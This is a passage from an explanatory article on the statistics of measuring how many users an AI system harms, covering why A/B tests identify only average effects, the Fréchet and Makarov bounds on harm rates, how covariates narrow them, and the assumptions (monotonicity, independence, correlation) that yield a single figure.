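# Can AI developers verify how many individuals their systems harm?

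## Why an average result can hide harmed users

The standard way to measure how an AI system affects its users is a randomised trial, which technology companies call an A/B test. The developer randomly assigns people to the new system or an alternative and compares how the two groups fare. This comparison gives an average effect, which can be positive even if some people end up worse off than they would have been without the system.

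When a system injures someone, other users' gains do not compensate that person. Developers also have a practical reason to look for harm that an average hides, because harm to individuals can change how users behave, damage a company's reputation and disrupt its operations, as *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) points out. Regulators have a reason too, because trial results feed into deployment decisions, safety thresholds and public policy, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026).

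Kallus, a researcher at Cornell University and Netflix, gives the example of a company that tests a new version of its product against the old one and finds that half of the users in each group renew their subscriptions. The average effect is zero, but the company cannot tell from these results how many users the new version harms. It may make no difference to anyone, because the same half of users would renew whichever version they got. Or it may cause everyone who would have left to renew and everyone who would have renewed to leave, helping half of the users and harming the other half. The share harmed could also fall between these extremes. For example, if each user's result under one version were unrelated to their result under the other, the new version would harm a quarter of users.

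### Two outcomes for each person

Statisticians describe this problem in terms of two potential outcomes for each person, one with the AI system and one without it. A trial reveals only one of the two. A user who left after getting the new version might have renewed under the old one or left anyway, and developers cannot tell which from any record of what that user did.

A developer judges harm against a baseline, such as no AI at all, the older model or standard care, and baselines vary considerably between trials. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 people tried to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios, some with help from a large language model and the rest with a source of their own choice. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which researchers offered to 5,960 American adults on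 the Google Health App, compared its AI with another chatbot that had only minimal instructions.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a given person counts as harmed. A patient might get bad advice from both a new chatbot and a simpler one, but do fine with a leaflet. The new chatbot harms this patient compared with the leaflet, but not compared with the simpler chatbot. A harm figure therefore means little without a stated baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to specify and justify theirs, whether it is no tool, a placebo interface, an alternative tool or standard practice.

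Once the baseline is fixed, and if the outcome is either bad or not, everyone belongs to one of four types.

| Type of person | With the AI system | Under the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed | Bad outcome | No bad outcome |
| Helped | No bad outcome | Bad outcome |
| Fine either way | No bad outcome | No bad outcome |
| Badly off either way | Bad outcome | Bad outcome |

*A Model of a Randomized Experiment* (Kowalski, 2019) uses blunter names for the groups in trials where the outcome is death: participants who would be killed, those who would be saved, those who would live either way, and those who would die either way.

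The harm rate is the share of people of the first type, who have the bad outcome with the system but would not have had it under the baseline. Kallus calls it the "fraction negatively affected", and *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives "treatment harm rate" as another name. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) sorts rival definitions of harm into three groups: those based on average effects, those based on what caused a bad outcome that has already happened, and those based on how many people a system would make worse off. The harm rate belongs to the third group.

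### What the average effect leaves out

The four types make it possible to write down exactly what a trial measures. Let b1 be the share of people who have the bad outcome if everyone gets the AI system, and b0 the share who have it if everyone gets the baseline. With the system, the people who do badly are the harmed and those who are badly off either way. Under the baseline, they are the helped and, again, those who are badly off either way. So:

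- b1 = share harmed + share badly off either way
- b0 = share helped + share badly off either way
- average effect = b1 − b0 = share harmed − share helped

People who do badly with or without the system count equally in both rates of bad outcomes, so they cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other. The difference is the share of people harmed minus the share helped. A difference of minus two percentage points could come from helping 2% of people and harming nobody, or from helping 12% and harming 10%.

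Kowalski shows how easily readers of a trial can miss harm that an average result hides. The PROWESS trial tested a drug on 1,690 patients with severe sepsis. Deaths within 28 days were 6 percentage points lower in the group with access to the drug than in the control group, where 31% died, and the article presenting the results described this as one additional life saved for every 16 patients. Kowalski points out that the drug saved one additional life *on net*. The figures would be the same if, out of every 100 patients, it saved six and killed none, or saved ten and killed four. The second case was plausible because the drug also raised the rate of serious bleeding by 1.5 percentage points, and such bleeding can kill a patient who would otherwise have recovered.

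Looking at smaller groups sometimes reveals harm that the average hides. *Beyond ATE* (Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi, 2025) gives the example of a new interface feature that makes experienced users more productive but confuses newcomers and drives them away. If the company knows who the newcomers are, it can detect the harm by comparing those who got the feature with those who did not.

However, the result for newcomers is also an average. Yan and colleagues note that a subgroup effect is still a comparison of two means, so it does not identify individuals who are worse off than they would otherwise have been. Wu and colleagues give the example of a drug that saves 80% of one group of patients and kills the other 20%, while in a second group it saves 60% and makes no difference to the rest. In both groups, the drug raises survival by 60 percentage points on average. If half of the unaffected patients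 in the second group would live regardless and half would die regardless, then 80% of each group would die without the drug and 20% would die with it. Comparing death rates therefore could not show that the drug kills a fifth of the patients in the first group and none in the second.

### What randomisation delivers

In an invented example, a company offers an AI assistant for health questions, and the bad outcome is an emergency hospital admission within three months. In the trial, 10% of people have the bad outcome without the assistant, which is the baseline, and 8% have it with the assistant. So b0 is 10%, b1 is 8%, and the average effect is minus 2 percentage points, which is a good result by any ordinary standard.

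Randomisation is what entitles the company to those two numbers. Because chance sorts people into the groups, each group contains, apart from the luck of the draw, the same mix of the four types. The admission rate in the assistant group is then a fair estimate of what would happen if everyone had the assistant, and the rate in the other group is a fair estimate of what would happen if nobody did. A comparison between people who chose to use the assistant and people who did not would lack this property, since the two sorts of people may differ in health, motivation or much else. (Randomisation can also go wrong in practice, for instance when people in the control group quietly use some other chatbot, or when the developer updates the model halfway through. Suppose that the company avoided all this.)

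Here are two populations that would both give the company its result, per 1,000 people.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmed | 0 | 30 |
| Helped | 20 | 50 |
| Badly off either way | 80 | 50 |
| Fine either way | 900 | 870 |
| Bad outcomes with the assistant | 80 | 80 |
| Bad outcomes under the baseline | 100 | 100 |

For every 1,000 users, the assistant prevents 20 emergency admissions and causes none in the first population, while in the second it prevents 50 and causes 30. A trial would show the same net reduction of 20 admissions in either population. But if a million people like those in the second population used the assistant, 30,000 of them would have an emergency admission that they would otherwise have avoided.

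### Why a bigger trial does not help

The company faces two kinds of uncertainty, and more data can reduce only the first, sampling error. With 1,000 people in each group, 100 admissions against 80 is weak evidence, because the 95% confidence interval for the average effect runs from a fall of about 4.5 percentage points to a rise of about 0.5. With 100,000 people in each group and the same rates, the interval shrinks to a fall of between 1.75 and 2.25 points. Even larger groups would narrow it further.

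The second kind concerns identification. Statisticians say that data identify a quantity if the distribution of the data fixes it to a single value, so that unlimited data of the same kind would reveal it. A randomised trial identifies b1, b0 and the average effect, but generally not the harm rate. Even with infinitely many participants, the company would know that b1 is exactly 8% and b0 exactly 10% but still could not tell the two populations in the table apart.

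Wu and colleagues explain this by counting unknowns and equations. There are four unknown shares, one for each type of person, but only three equations. Two give the rates in the trial, and the third requires the shares to add up to 100%. In any population that fits the data, if one percentage point of people moves from "badly off either way" to "harmed" and another moves from "fine either way" to "helped", both rates stay the same. Moving three points in each of these ways turns Population 1 into Population 2. Such shifts can continue in either direction only until one of the types has no people left, so a trial sets a lower and an upper limit on the harm rate but can't determine its exact value.

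Kallus proved that a trial can identify the harm rate only in degenerate cases. For a switch of the whole population from one version to the other, the trial identifies the rate only if people with the same recorded characteristics all have the same outcome under one of the versions. For example, an assistant under which nobody had the bad outcome would harm nobody in this sense. Few outcomes that a developer would worry about are that predictable.

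The same problem arises in simulated trials, where researchers choose both potential outcomes for every person. The simulations in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) pair the outcomes to make the harm rate as high as possible, but any other pairing would have produced the same observed data, and so the same results for any method of analysis. Qi and Xiong (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Harms*, make a related point about AI models that simulate patients. They describe mechanisms that agree on the risk under each treatment, but switching treatments harms nobody under one mechanism and a third of patients under another. Checking a simulator's predicted risks against real ones would therefore not show whether it had the right mechanism.

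*Counting Defiers* (Christy and Kowalski, 2024) argues that a cleverer analysis of the same trial can reveal a little more about how many people an intervention pushes the wrong way, whom economists call "defiers". It imagines a doctor with six patients who smoke. The doctor picks three at random and offers them money to quit. Two of those three quit, and so does one of the other three. If those rates hold for all six patients, four would quit with the offer and two would quit without it. The offer might then put off zero, one or two patients who would otherwise have quit. The paper counts how many of the 20 possible ways of picking three patients would have led to this result. The answer is 8 if the offer puts off nobody, 6 if it puts off one patient and 12 if it puts off two. The result is therefore somewhat more likely if the offer backfired on two patients, even though the average effect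 is the same in all three cases.

This qualification is real, but it helps a developer only a little. Christy and Kowalski describe the evidence as weak. When they applied the method to a trial of payments to 612 pregnant smokers, the best estimate was that the payments harmed no one, but the range of plausible answers reached 71 women, or 12% of the sample. The method also applies only to the people in the trial, whose types are fixed and whom the experimenter assigned to groups by a known lottery. The wider population from which they came will use the assistant after its release, and the data contain no information about that population's harm rate beyond what b1 and b0 already imply.

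## The range of harm rates a randomised trial allows

A trial cannot determine a single harm rate, but it can rule out many values. In the health assistant example, 8% of people have an emergency admission with the assistant and 10% without it. The harm rate cannot be 20%, because everyone the assistant harms has an emergency admission with it, and only 8% of people do. Similar reasoning gives exact lower and upper limits on the harm rate for any trial with a yes-or-no outcome.

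### Deriving the limits

The table below sorts the population by both potential outcomes. The trial gives the row and column totals, but the four shares inside are unknown. Let s be the share of people who are badly off either way.

| | Bad outcome under the baseline | No bad outcome under the baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome with the system | s (badly off either way) | b1 − s (harmed) | b1 |
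| No bad outcome with the system | b0 − s (helped) | 1 − b0 − b1 + s (fine either way) | 1 − b1 |
| Total | b0 | 1 − b0 | 1 |

The value of s determines the other three shares, because each row and column has to add up to its total. *Individual Treatment Effect* (Zhang and Richardson, 2025) sets the problem out this way, with s as the only number the trial leaves unknown about the four types.

No share can be negative. This means that s cannot exceed b1 or b0, and that it cannot fall below 0 or below b0 + b1 − 1. The harm rate is b1 − s, so it is lowest when s is as large as these conditions allow and highest when s is as small as they allow. Working this out gives:

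- floor = max(0, b1 − b0)
- ceiling = min(b1, 1 − b0)

Statisticians call these the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet, who published the inequality behind them in 1935. The lower bound holds because, if bad outcomes are more common with the system than under the baseline, the system must harm at least enough people to account for the difference. The upper bound holds because everyone harmed does badly with the system and would do well without it, so the number harmed cannot exceed the size of either group.

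For the health assistant, the floor is max(0, 8% − 10%) = 0%, and the ceiling is min(8%, 90%) = 8%. Here are populations that reach each end, with counts per 1,000 people.

| | At the floor | At the ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmed | 0 | 80 |
| Helped | 20 | 100 |
| Badly off either way | 80 | 0 |
| Fine either way | 900 | 820 |
| Bad outcomes with the assistant | 80 | 80 |
| Bad outcomes under the baseline | 100 | 100 |

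The population at the floor is Population 1 from the earlier comparison, in which the assistant causes no admissions. In the population at the ceiling, nobody would be admitted both with and without the assistant, so the assistant prevents all 100 of the admissions that would otherwise have happened and causes 80 new ones. Values in between are also possible. For example, a population drawn half from each of these would have a harm rate of 4% and produce the same trial results. The bounds are therefore sharp, and the company can't narrow them without more data or a further assumption.

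The trial provides no evidence against the population at the ceiling, though it may seem far-fetched that the assistant would reverse the outcome for everyone at risk. An argument against this population would have to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the assistant works that justifies monotonicity, the assumption that the assistant harms no one.

Zhang and Richardson also ask what we can predict about one person from a trial. Suppose the company wants a list of possible effects (harmed, unaffected, helped) that has at least a 95% chance of including a randomly chosen person's true effect, whichever population consistent with the trial results is the real one. If the rate of bad outcomes is between 5% and 95% in both groups of the trial, the list must contain all three effects. The health assistant's trial meets this condition. The assistant might harm up to 8% of people and help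 up to 10%, so the company must include both possibilities.

### Rare outcomes

Most injuries that a safety team worries about are rare. For a rare outcome, the ceiling on the harm rate is b1, the frequency of the outcome among people given the system. The other limit, 1 − b0, is the share of people who would have been fine under the baseline, which is nearly everyone when the outcome is rare. This limit is lower than b1 only if b0 and b1 add up to more than 100%.

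The control group therefore does not affect the ceiling. If one person in 10,000 suffers some injury when everyone has the system, then the system injures at most one in 10,000, however common the injury is under the baseline. That rate may be reassuringly low, but the trial cannot rule out that the system caused all of those injuries, even if injuries were twice as common in the control group. The floor does depend on the control group, and it rises above zero only when the injury is more common with the system than under the baseline.

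When the bad outcome is very common, the harm rate can be no higher than the share of the control group who avoid that outcome. Zhang and Richardson simulate a trial with 50,000 participants in which a treatment cures 3% of people, harms 1% and makes no difference to the rest. The bad outcome is a failure to recover, and 1.04% of the control group recover, compared with 3.03% of the treated group. The treatment can only harm someone who would have recovered without it, so the harm rate lies between 0% and 1.04%. The true rate, which the simulation set at 1%, is almost at the top of that range, even though the average effect is clearly positive.

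### How recorded characteristics narrow the range

Trials usually record covariates, such as age or earlier symptoms, and these can narrow the range. Suppose half the participants in the assistant's trial had a long-term illness, and their results differed sharply from those of the other half. The company can calculate a floor and a ceiling for each group, then average the two floors and the two ceilings.

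| | b0 | b1 | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Long-term illness (half of people) | 16% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| No long-term illness (half of people) | 4% | 14% | 10% | 14% |
| Average of the two groups | 10% | 8% | 5% | 8% |
| Everyone pooled, ignoring illness | 10% | 8% | 0% | 8% |

The overall rates are the same as before, but the share of people the assistant harms must now be between 5% and 8%, instead of between 0% and 8%.

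The minimum harm rate rose because the average effect has opposite signs in the two groups. Among people without a long-term illness, the assistant raises admissions by 10 percentage points, so it must harm at least 10% of them. In the pooled figures, the large fall in admissions among people with an illness cancels out this increase. Calculating the minimum for each group separately prevents this, because a benefit to people in one group does not undo harm to people in the other.

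The ceiling stayed at 8% because b1 is smaller than 1 − b0 in both groups. Each group's ceiling is therefore its own b1, and the average of the two is the overall b1. The ceiling can fall only if b1 is smaller than 1 − b0 in some groups and larger in others.

Suppose instead that 10% of the participants are very frail, and that most of them end up in hospital whatever they do.

| | b0 | b1 | Floor | Ceiling |
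|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Frail (10% of people) | 82% | 62% | 0% | 18% |
| Not frail (90% of people) | 2% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Weighted average | 10% | 8% | 0% | 3.6% |

Only 18% of frail people would have stayed out of hospital without the assistant, so it can harm at most 18% of them, even though 62% are admitted with it. Analysing frail people separately lowers the maximum harm rate for the whole population from 8% to 3.6%. In the pooled analysis, it was possible that everyone admitted with the assistant would otherwise have stayed out of hospital. The company can rule that out once it knows that most of those admitted are frail people, who would mostly have gone to hospital anyway.

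This means, awkwardly for developers, that for rare injuries covariates are better at revealing harm than at ruling it out. To raise the floor, a company needs to find a group that does worse on average, but to lower the ceiling on a rare outcome, it needs to find people for whom the outcome is so common that b0 and b1 add up to more than 100%. Age and medical history might identify people who are very likely to go to hospital, but few characteristics could predict an injury that happens to one person in 10,000.

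### The sharp bounds with covariates

Kallus proved that the procedure in these examples makes the best possible use of the covariates. Write b1(x) and b0(x) for the rates of bad outcomes among people with characteristics x. The sharp bounds are:

- floor = the average over all people of max(0, b1(x) − b0(x))
- ceiling = the average over all people of min(b1(x), 1 − b0(x))

The proof applies Fréchet's inequality to each set of characteristics separately and then constructs a full population that reaches each end of the range. It also covers data from outside trials if the recorded characteristics account for every relevant difference between people who got the system and people who did not, a condition that a randomised trial guarantees by design.

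Averaging the ranges from separate groups never gives a wider range than pooling the groups. Yan and colleagues trace this to Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages. It implies that taking the maximum within each group and then averaging gives a floor at least as high as averaging first. For the ceiling, which uses the minimum instead, the result is at least as low.

A calculation in Kallus's proof also gives the width of the range, from floor to ceiling. It finds the smallest of four numbers for each set of characteristics: b1(x), 1 − b1(x), b0(x) and 1 − b0(x). The width is the average of these smallest numbers. In the example with long-term illness, they are 2% and 4%, which average 3%, the width of the range from 5% to 8%. The trial identifies the harm rate only if one of the four numbers is zero for practically everyone. This is the degenerate case described earlier, in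 which people with the same characteristics all have the same outcome under one of the two versions, though the version can differ from group to group. In one of Kallus's simulations, the range runs from 0% to 50% when the characteristics predict nothing and shrinks towards 25% as they become more predictive.

Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, showed that dividing users into four groups can narrow the range as much as dividing them into thousands. Two questions define the groups: is the bad outcome more likely with the system than under the baseline, and do b0(x) and b1(x) add up to more than 100%? Everyone within a group has the same answer to both, so pooling them does not widen the range. One of the questions is enough to get only the floor or only the ceiling. Dividing the four groups further never widens the range in principle, but it leaves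 fewer people in each group for making estimates.

### Outcomes on a scale

Many outcomes have more than two levels. Symptoms can be absent, mild or severe, and a test score can take hundreds of values. The system then harms a person if their outcome is worse with it than under the baseline. The sharp limits on the harm rate in this case are named after G. D. Makarov, who derived them in 1982 to answer a question from the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov.

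Comparing the two groups at every level of severity gives the lowest harm rate the trial allows. If 60% of people are at least mildly ill with the system and only 40% under the baseline, at least 20% of people are that ill with the system but would not be under the baseline. The lowest possible harm rate is the largest amount by which the system's percentage exceeds the baseline's at any level, or zero if it never does.

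Each outcome level k gives an upper limit on the harm rate. Anyone the system harms must either do worse than k with the system or do better than k under the baseline, because otherwise the system would leave them no worse off. The harm rate therefore cannot exceed the share of people who do worse than k with the system plus the share who do better than k under the baseline. The ceiling is the smallest such sum across all values of k.

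Suppose that a trial of the health assistant also measured symptoms after three months.

| Symptoms | With the assistant | Under the baseline |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 40% | 60% |
| Mild | 50% | 10% |
| Severe | 10% | 30% |

Symptoms scored as 0, 1 and 2 average 0.7 in both groups, so the average effect is zero. But 60% of people have at least mild symptoms with the assistant, against 40% without it, so the floor is 20%. The ceiling is 60%, the smallest of the sums given by setting k at "none" (60% + 0%), "mild" (10% + 60%) and "severe" (0% + 70%). The assistant therefore harms between 20% and 60% of people. At the lower end, it moves 20% of people from no symptoms to mild ones, while another 20% improve from severe to mild. At the upper end, it causes symptoms in everyone who would have had none and removes them from everyone else. With a yes-or-no outcome and no covariates, an average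 effect of zero always gives a floor of zero. An outcome on a scale can reveal harm even when the average effect is zero, because the trial measures more than one threshold.

Measuring outcomes on a scale can also make the ceiling very high. Suppose that three levels are equally common in both groups. In the worst case, two thirds of people each get one step worse and those at the worst level jump to the best. A complete reversal, in which the best-off swap places with the worst-off, would make only a third of people worse off. Zhang and Richardson, following earlier work by the economists Yanqin Fan and Sang Soo Park, note that on a scale the extremes of the range need not come from perfect agreement or perfect opposition between the two outcomes. With ten equally common levels, the ceiling is 90%. A company that measures outcomes finely may therefore want to count only deteriorations above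 a certain size, which Kallus's theorem for outcomes on a scale allows.

*Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (Gabriel, Sachs and Jensen, 2023) extends the bounds for outcomes with ordered levels to trials in which some participants do not follow their assignment, such as when people in a control group use a chatbot anyway.

### From formulas to estimates

James Heckman, Jeffrey Smith and Nancy Clements applied these limits to the evaluation of social programmes in 1997. Liang and Wu recount that Gadbury and colleagues derived the range for yes-or-no outcomes in trials without covariates in 2004, and that Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues added covariates in 2013. Fan and Park worked out bounds for outcomes on a scale, with and without covariates, in 2010. All of these formulas take the rates of bad outcomes as given. But in practice, a company that uses covariates has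 to estimate those rates, b1(x) and b0(x), from a limited number of people.

If a company trains a model to predict each person's risk with and without the system and puts the predictions into the formulas, random errors in the predictions make the range too narrow. Suppose that the assistant makes no difference to anyone, but the estimated change in risk is plus 4 percentage points for half of the people and minus 4 for the other half. These errors cancel in the average effect but not in the floor, because the formula replaces every negative number with zero. The company would therefore report that the assistant harms at least 2% of people. Similar errors pull the ceiling down. In a safety claim, a range that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide.

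In one set of simulations, Liang and Wu ran 1,000 trials with 500 participants each and a true harm rate of 0.1%. They predicted risks with a simple method based on the most similar participants. When they put these predictions directly into the formulas, the range averaged 2.5% to 11.7% and did not contain the true rate in any of the trials.

Kallus's solution is to use the learned model mainly for sorting people, and to let the trial's own outcomes supply the numbers. For the floor, it works roughly as follows:

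1. Split the participants into several parts, say five, and set one part aside.
2. Use the other parts to learn which characteristics go with a higher risk under the system than under the baseline.
3. In the part set aside, flag the people with those characteristics. Estimate how much the system raises the rate of bad outcomes among them, and multiply this by their share of the population.
4. Repeat this with each part in turn, average the results and calculate a confidence interval.

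For the ceiling, the model estimates for whom b0(x) and b1(x) total more than 100%. The method then uses the average of 1 − b0 for those people and the average of b1 for everyone else. The full algorithm also uses predicted risks to reduce random noise. In a trial, these predictions can't bias the result because the company knows each person's chance of getting the system.

The main advantage of this method is that its estimated floor remains true even when the model sorts people badly. The true floor is the net increase in bad outcomes among the people whose risk goes up. Any other selection leaves out some of them or includes people whose risk goes down, so it yields a smaller increase. In the example with long-term illness, suppose that the model misclassifies a random fifth of each group. It then flags 80% of the people without an illness, among whom admissions rise by 10 percentage points,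 and 20% of the people with one, among whom they fall by 14. The estimated floor drops from 5% to 2.6%, which is less informative, but it is still true that the assistant harms at least 2.6% of people.

Sorting someone wrongly can likewise only raise the ceiling, because it means using the larger of the two limits where the smaller one would do. A model that did not separate out the frail group in the other example would give a ceiling of 8% instead of 3.6%. Kallus proved that the bounds therefore stay valid in large samples, though wider than necessary, even if the model has learned the wrong functions. Outside a trial, this guarantee also requires the analyst to be right about either who gets the system or what the risks are.

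Liang and Wu's estimator uses the same idea. It uses one part of the data to sort people into the four groups and another part to count bad outcomes in each, with no further modelling. In the simulations above, the same crude prediction method gave ranges that averaged 0.1% to 15.2% and contained the true value in 77% of trials. The rest missed it because the true value was so close to the lower limit that ordinary sampling error could push the estimated limit above it. Confidence intervals that allow for this error, set at a nominal level of 75%, contained the true value about 98% of the time across the simulations.

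They also applied the estimator to ACTG 175, a trial of HIV treatments, comparing a combination of two drugs with a single drug. The bad outcome was that a patient's count of CD4 immune cells had not risen after about 20 weeks. This was 11.9 percentage points less common with the combination. Without covariates, the share of patients whom the combination harmed could be anywhere from 0% to 43.6%. With covariates, a version of the estimator that used a random forest, a common machine-learning method, to sort patients narrowed the range to between 0.4% and 31.8%. Versions that used other methods gave similar ranges. Allowing for sampling error brought the lower bound back to zero, so the trial offers no firm evidence that the combination harmed anyone. The upper bound fell substantially because the bad outcome was common. Its rates in the two groups add up to about 100%, so even modest differences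 between patients put the total above 100% for some and below it for others. A developer studying rare injuries is unlikely to see a similar improvement.

For outcomes on a scale, the company has to learn the whole distribution of outcomes for each set of characteristics. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (2024) computes Makarov's bounds from these distributions, using a formula in simple cases and a search over a grid of possible values in others. Confidence intervals for the bounds are harder to compute. According to *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects* (2024), Fan and Park did not pursue them for their bounds with covariates because the statistical behaviour of the estimates was intractable. That paper avoids the problem by adjusting for covariates so that the bounds are valid even if the adjustment is wrong, and sharp if it is right. Kallus's method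 offers similar protection for yes-or-no outcomes.

### The French job-counselling trial

Kallus tested the method on a large French trial of help for unemployed people. The trial, described in Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand's *Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers* (2014), compared intensive counselling from the public employment service with counselling from private firms. A third group received only the standard service. The sample was 44,000 job seekers at about 216 public agencies, according to *Accompagnement des demandeurs d'emploi*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials.

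In Kallus's analysis, the bad outcome is remaining unemployed after six months. Suppose the government replaced private counselling with public counselling. Behaghel and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between offering the two, and the estimated average effect of the switch was slightly positive. A government might well make the switch to save money. It would harm people who would find a job within six months with private counselling but not with public counselling.

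Without covariates, the floor for this switch was zero, so the switch might harm nobody. The floors for moving people from the standard service to either kind of counselling were also zero. With covariates, all three floors were above zero, and so were the lower ends of their confidence intervals. That is strong evidence that each change would leave some people without a job they would otherwise have found, although each looked neutral or beneficial on average. The analysis used simple linear models to sort people. By the argument above, errors in those models would have made harm harder to detect.

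The trial is less decisive about how many people would be harmed. Across all six possible switches between the three services, the estimated lower bounds on the share harmed were no higher than about 6%, while the upper bounds ranged from roughly 22% to 26%. Kallus describes the covariates as somewhat uninformative. The trial therefore supports the claim that some job seekers would lose from replacing private counselling with public counselling, but they could be a small minority or more than a fifth of the total.

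Kallus's *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022) examines the same trial with a different measure, the average effect on the worst-affected part of the population. It also finds a small overall benefit alongside a negative impact on a substantial group. For yes-or-no outcomes, the harm rate and the overall average effect together determine this measure. For example, if a system harms 5% of people, they make up half of the worst-affected tenth.

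A developer can't tell from these figures which individuals lose out. Kallus suggests starting with the people whose characteristics go with a zero or negative average effect, since the lower bound on the harm rate comes from them. The figures also apply only to the population in the trial. If the trial attracts healthier or more experienced people than the product later does, the harm rate among real users may lie outside the estimated range. The developer can correct this by reweighting the participants to resemble those users, but only if the recorded characteristics account for the difference between the two populations.

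## Assumptions that turn the range into one number

In the health assistant's trial, b0 is 10%, b1 is 8%, and the harm rate could be anything from 0% to 8%. To get a single number, the company has to assume how people's outcomes with the assistant relate to their outcomes without it. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) lists the usual assumptions: monotonicity, independence, a chosen correlation, and a copula, which is a model of how two outcomes depend on each other. A trial never shows both outcomes for the same person, so it can rule out some assumptions but can't establish which one is right.

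### Two kinds of monotonicity

Monotonicity means that the system moves everyone's outcome in one direction only. The direction matters a great deal:

- **No harm:** everyone who has the bad outcome with the system would also have had it under the baseline. The harm rate is then zero, and the share helped is b0 − b1, or 2% for the assistant.
- **No help:** the system doesn't prevent the bad outcome for anyone. The harm rate is then b1 − b0.

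An audit that assumes a system harms nobody cannot test whether it does. People often make this assumption without saying so. *Personalized Decision Making* (2022) shows that the average effect equals the share of people helped only if the treatment harms nobody, and criticizes analysts for relying on this equality indiscriminately, even for treatments that may harm some patients. Reading the PROWESS result as one life saved for every 16 patients also assumes that the treatment killed nobody.

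Assuming that a change helped nobody is less circular, and the assumption could suit a change that only takes something away. Suppose a company removes a safety warning from its product and the share of users injured rises from 2% to 3%. If removing the warning protected nobody, it injured exactly 1% of users.

Both assumptions give the lowest number in the range. If bad outcomes become less common, assuming the system harms no one gives zero, and if they become more common, assuming it helps no one gives the size of the increase. A developer who assumes monotonicity therefore always reports the most favourable figure the data permit.

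### How data can refute monotonicity

If the assistant harms no one, admissions can't be more common with it than without it, either overall or in any group the company can define by covariates. If it helps no one, they can't be less common. The overall fall from 10% to 8% therefore rules out "no help" but is compatible with "no harm".

Both assumptions fail in the example with long-term illness, because admissions rose among people without an illness and fell among people with one. The company could still assume that the assistant harms nobody with an illness and helps nobody without one. The harm rate would then be 5%, which is again the floor.

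If the floor is above zero, the "no harm" assumption is false, so methods for estimating the floor also test the assumption. Kallus analysed the French job-counselling trial and refuted the assumption for three different changes of service. A company that searches many subgroups for one that did worse will find some by chance, which is why the confidence interval matters.

*Probabilities of Causation* (2013) derives a further test that uses data on ordinary use. Suppose that people from the same population can choose whether to use the assistant. If it harms no one, 8% will have an admission whatever they choose, and the only others who could have one are the 2% whom the assistant would help, if they choose not to use it. The admission rate must therefore lie between 8% and 10%. A rate of 11% would show that the assistant harms some people, or that the trial's participants came from a different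 population.

Passing these tests doesn't confirm monotonicity. Population 2, in which the assistant harms 3% of people and helps 5%, gives the same trial results as Population 1, in which it harms nobody. *Bayesian inference for a principal stratum estimand to assess the treatment effect* (2018) concludes that researchers ultimately have to justify monotonicity from knowledge of the subject. *The Probability of Causation* (2017), which considers using the assumption to decide whether a treatment caused one person's outcome, calls it appealing but "perhaps overstrong".

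### Independence and correlation

Instead of ruling out harm or help, the company could assume that a person's outcome with the assistant is unrelated to their outcome without it. Under this assumption, called independence, the harm rate is the product of two shares that the trial reveals:

b1 × (1 − b0) = 8% × 90% = 7.2%

For an uncommon outcome, assuming independence is close to assuming the worst case. It implies that only 10% of the people who go to hospital with the assistant would have gone without it, the same proportion as in the whole population. But people who go to hospital are mostly ill, and many of them would have gone anyway.

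A more plausible version assumes independence only among people with the same covariates. In the earlier example with frail participants, the assistant would then harm 11.2% of frail people (62% × 18%) and 2% of everyone else (2% × 98%), or 2.9% of people overall. Assuming independence therefore gives a harm rate of 2.9% if the company recorded who was frail and 7.2% if it didn't.

Wu and colleagues replace independence with a correlation, r, that the analyst chooses. For two yes-or-no outcomes, the correlation is s − b1 × b0 divided by the product of the two standard deviations, where s is again the share of people who are badly off either way. Since the harm rate is b1 − s, rearranging gives:

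harm rate = b1(1 − b0) − r × √[b1(1 − b1) × b0(1 − b0)]

For the assistant, the harm rate is 7.2% − 8.14% × r, where r is the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 gives a harm rate of about 3.1%. At that correlation, about 61% of the people who go to hospital after using the assistant would have gone without it too, compared with 10% under independence.

In this trial, the harm rate must be between 0% and 8%, which limits the correlation to between about −0.10 (8% harm) and 0.88 (0% harm). Choosing a correlation in that range is therefore equivalent to choosing a harm rate.

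An expert who can't give an exact value for the correlation may still be able to give a range, or at least a sign. In *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023) assume only that the correlation isn't negative, which means the harm rate is at most what it would be if the outcomes with and without treatment were independent. They argue that this assumption is easy to satisfy in practice because, for example, a patient's general health affects the outcome with or without treatment, and a teacher's knowledge affects results with or without a financial incentive.

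| Assumption about the assistant | Harm rate |
|---|---:|
| None | 0% to 8% |
| Correlation of zero or more | 0% to 7.2% |
| Correlation between 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.5% to 4.8% |
| Correlation of exactly 0.5 | 3.1% |
| Independence | 7.2% |
| No harm | 0% |
| No help | Refuted by the trial |

Knowing only the sign of the correlation barely lowers the ceiling here, and it has almost no effect for rarer outcomes. If an injury happens to one person in 10,000 both with and without the system, the ceiling is one in 10,000, and assuming a non-negative correlation lowers it by only a ten-thousandth of its value. To show that the system causes few of those injuries, the company would need to justify assuming a substantial positive correlation.

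### Testing how much the answer depends on the assumption

Wu and colleagues use their formula for a sensitivity analysis, in which they recalculate the harm rate for every plausible correlation to see how much the conclusion changes. They applied it to data on 5,735 critically ill patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter inserted into the artery that leads to the lungs. The data did not come from a trial, so the analysis had to assume that 72 recorded characteristics accounted for every relevant difference between patients who had the procedure and those who did not. After adjustment, the procedure raised the 30-day death rate by 5.5 percentage points.

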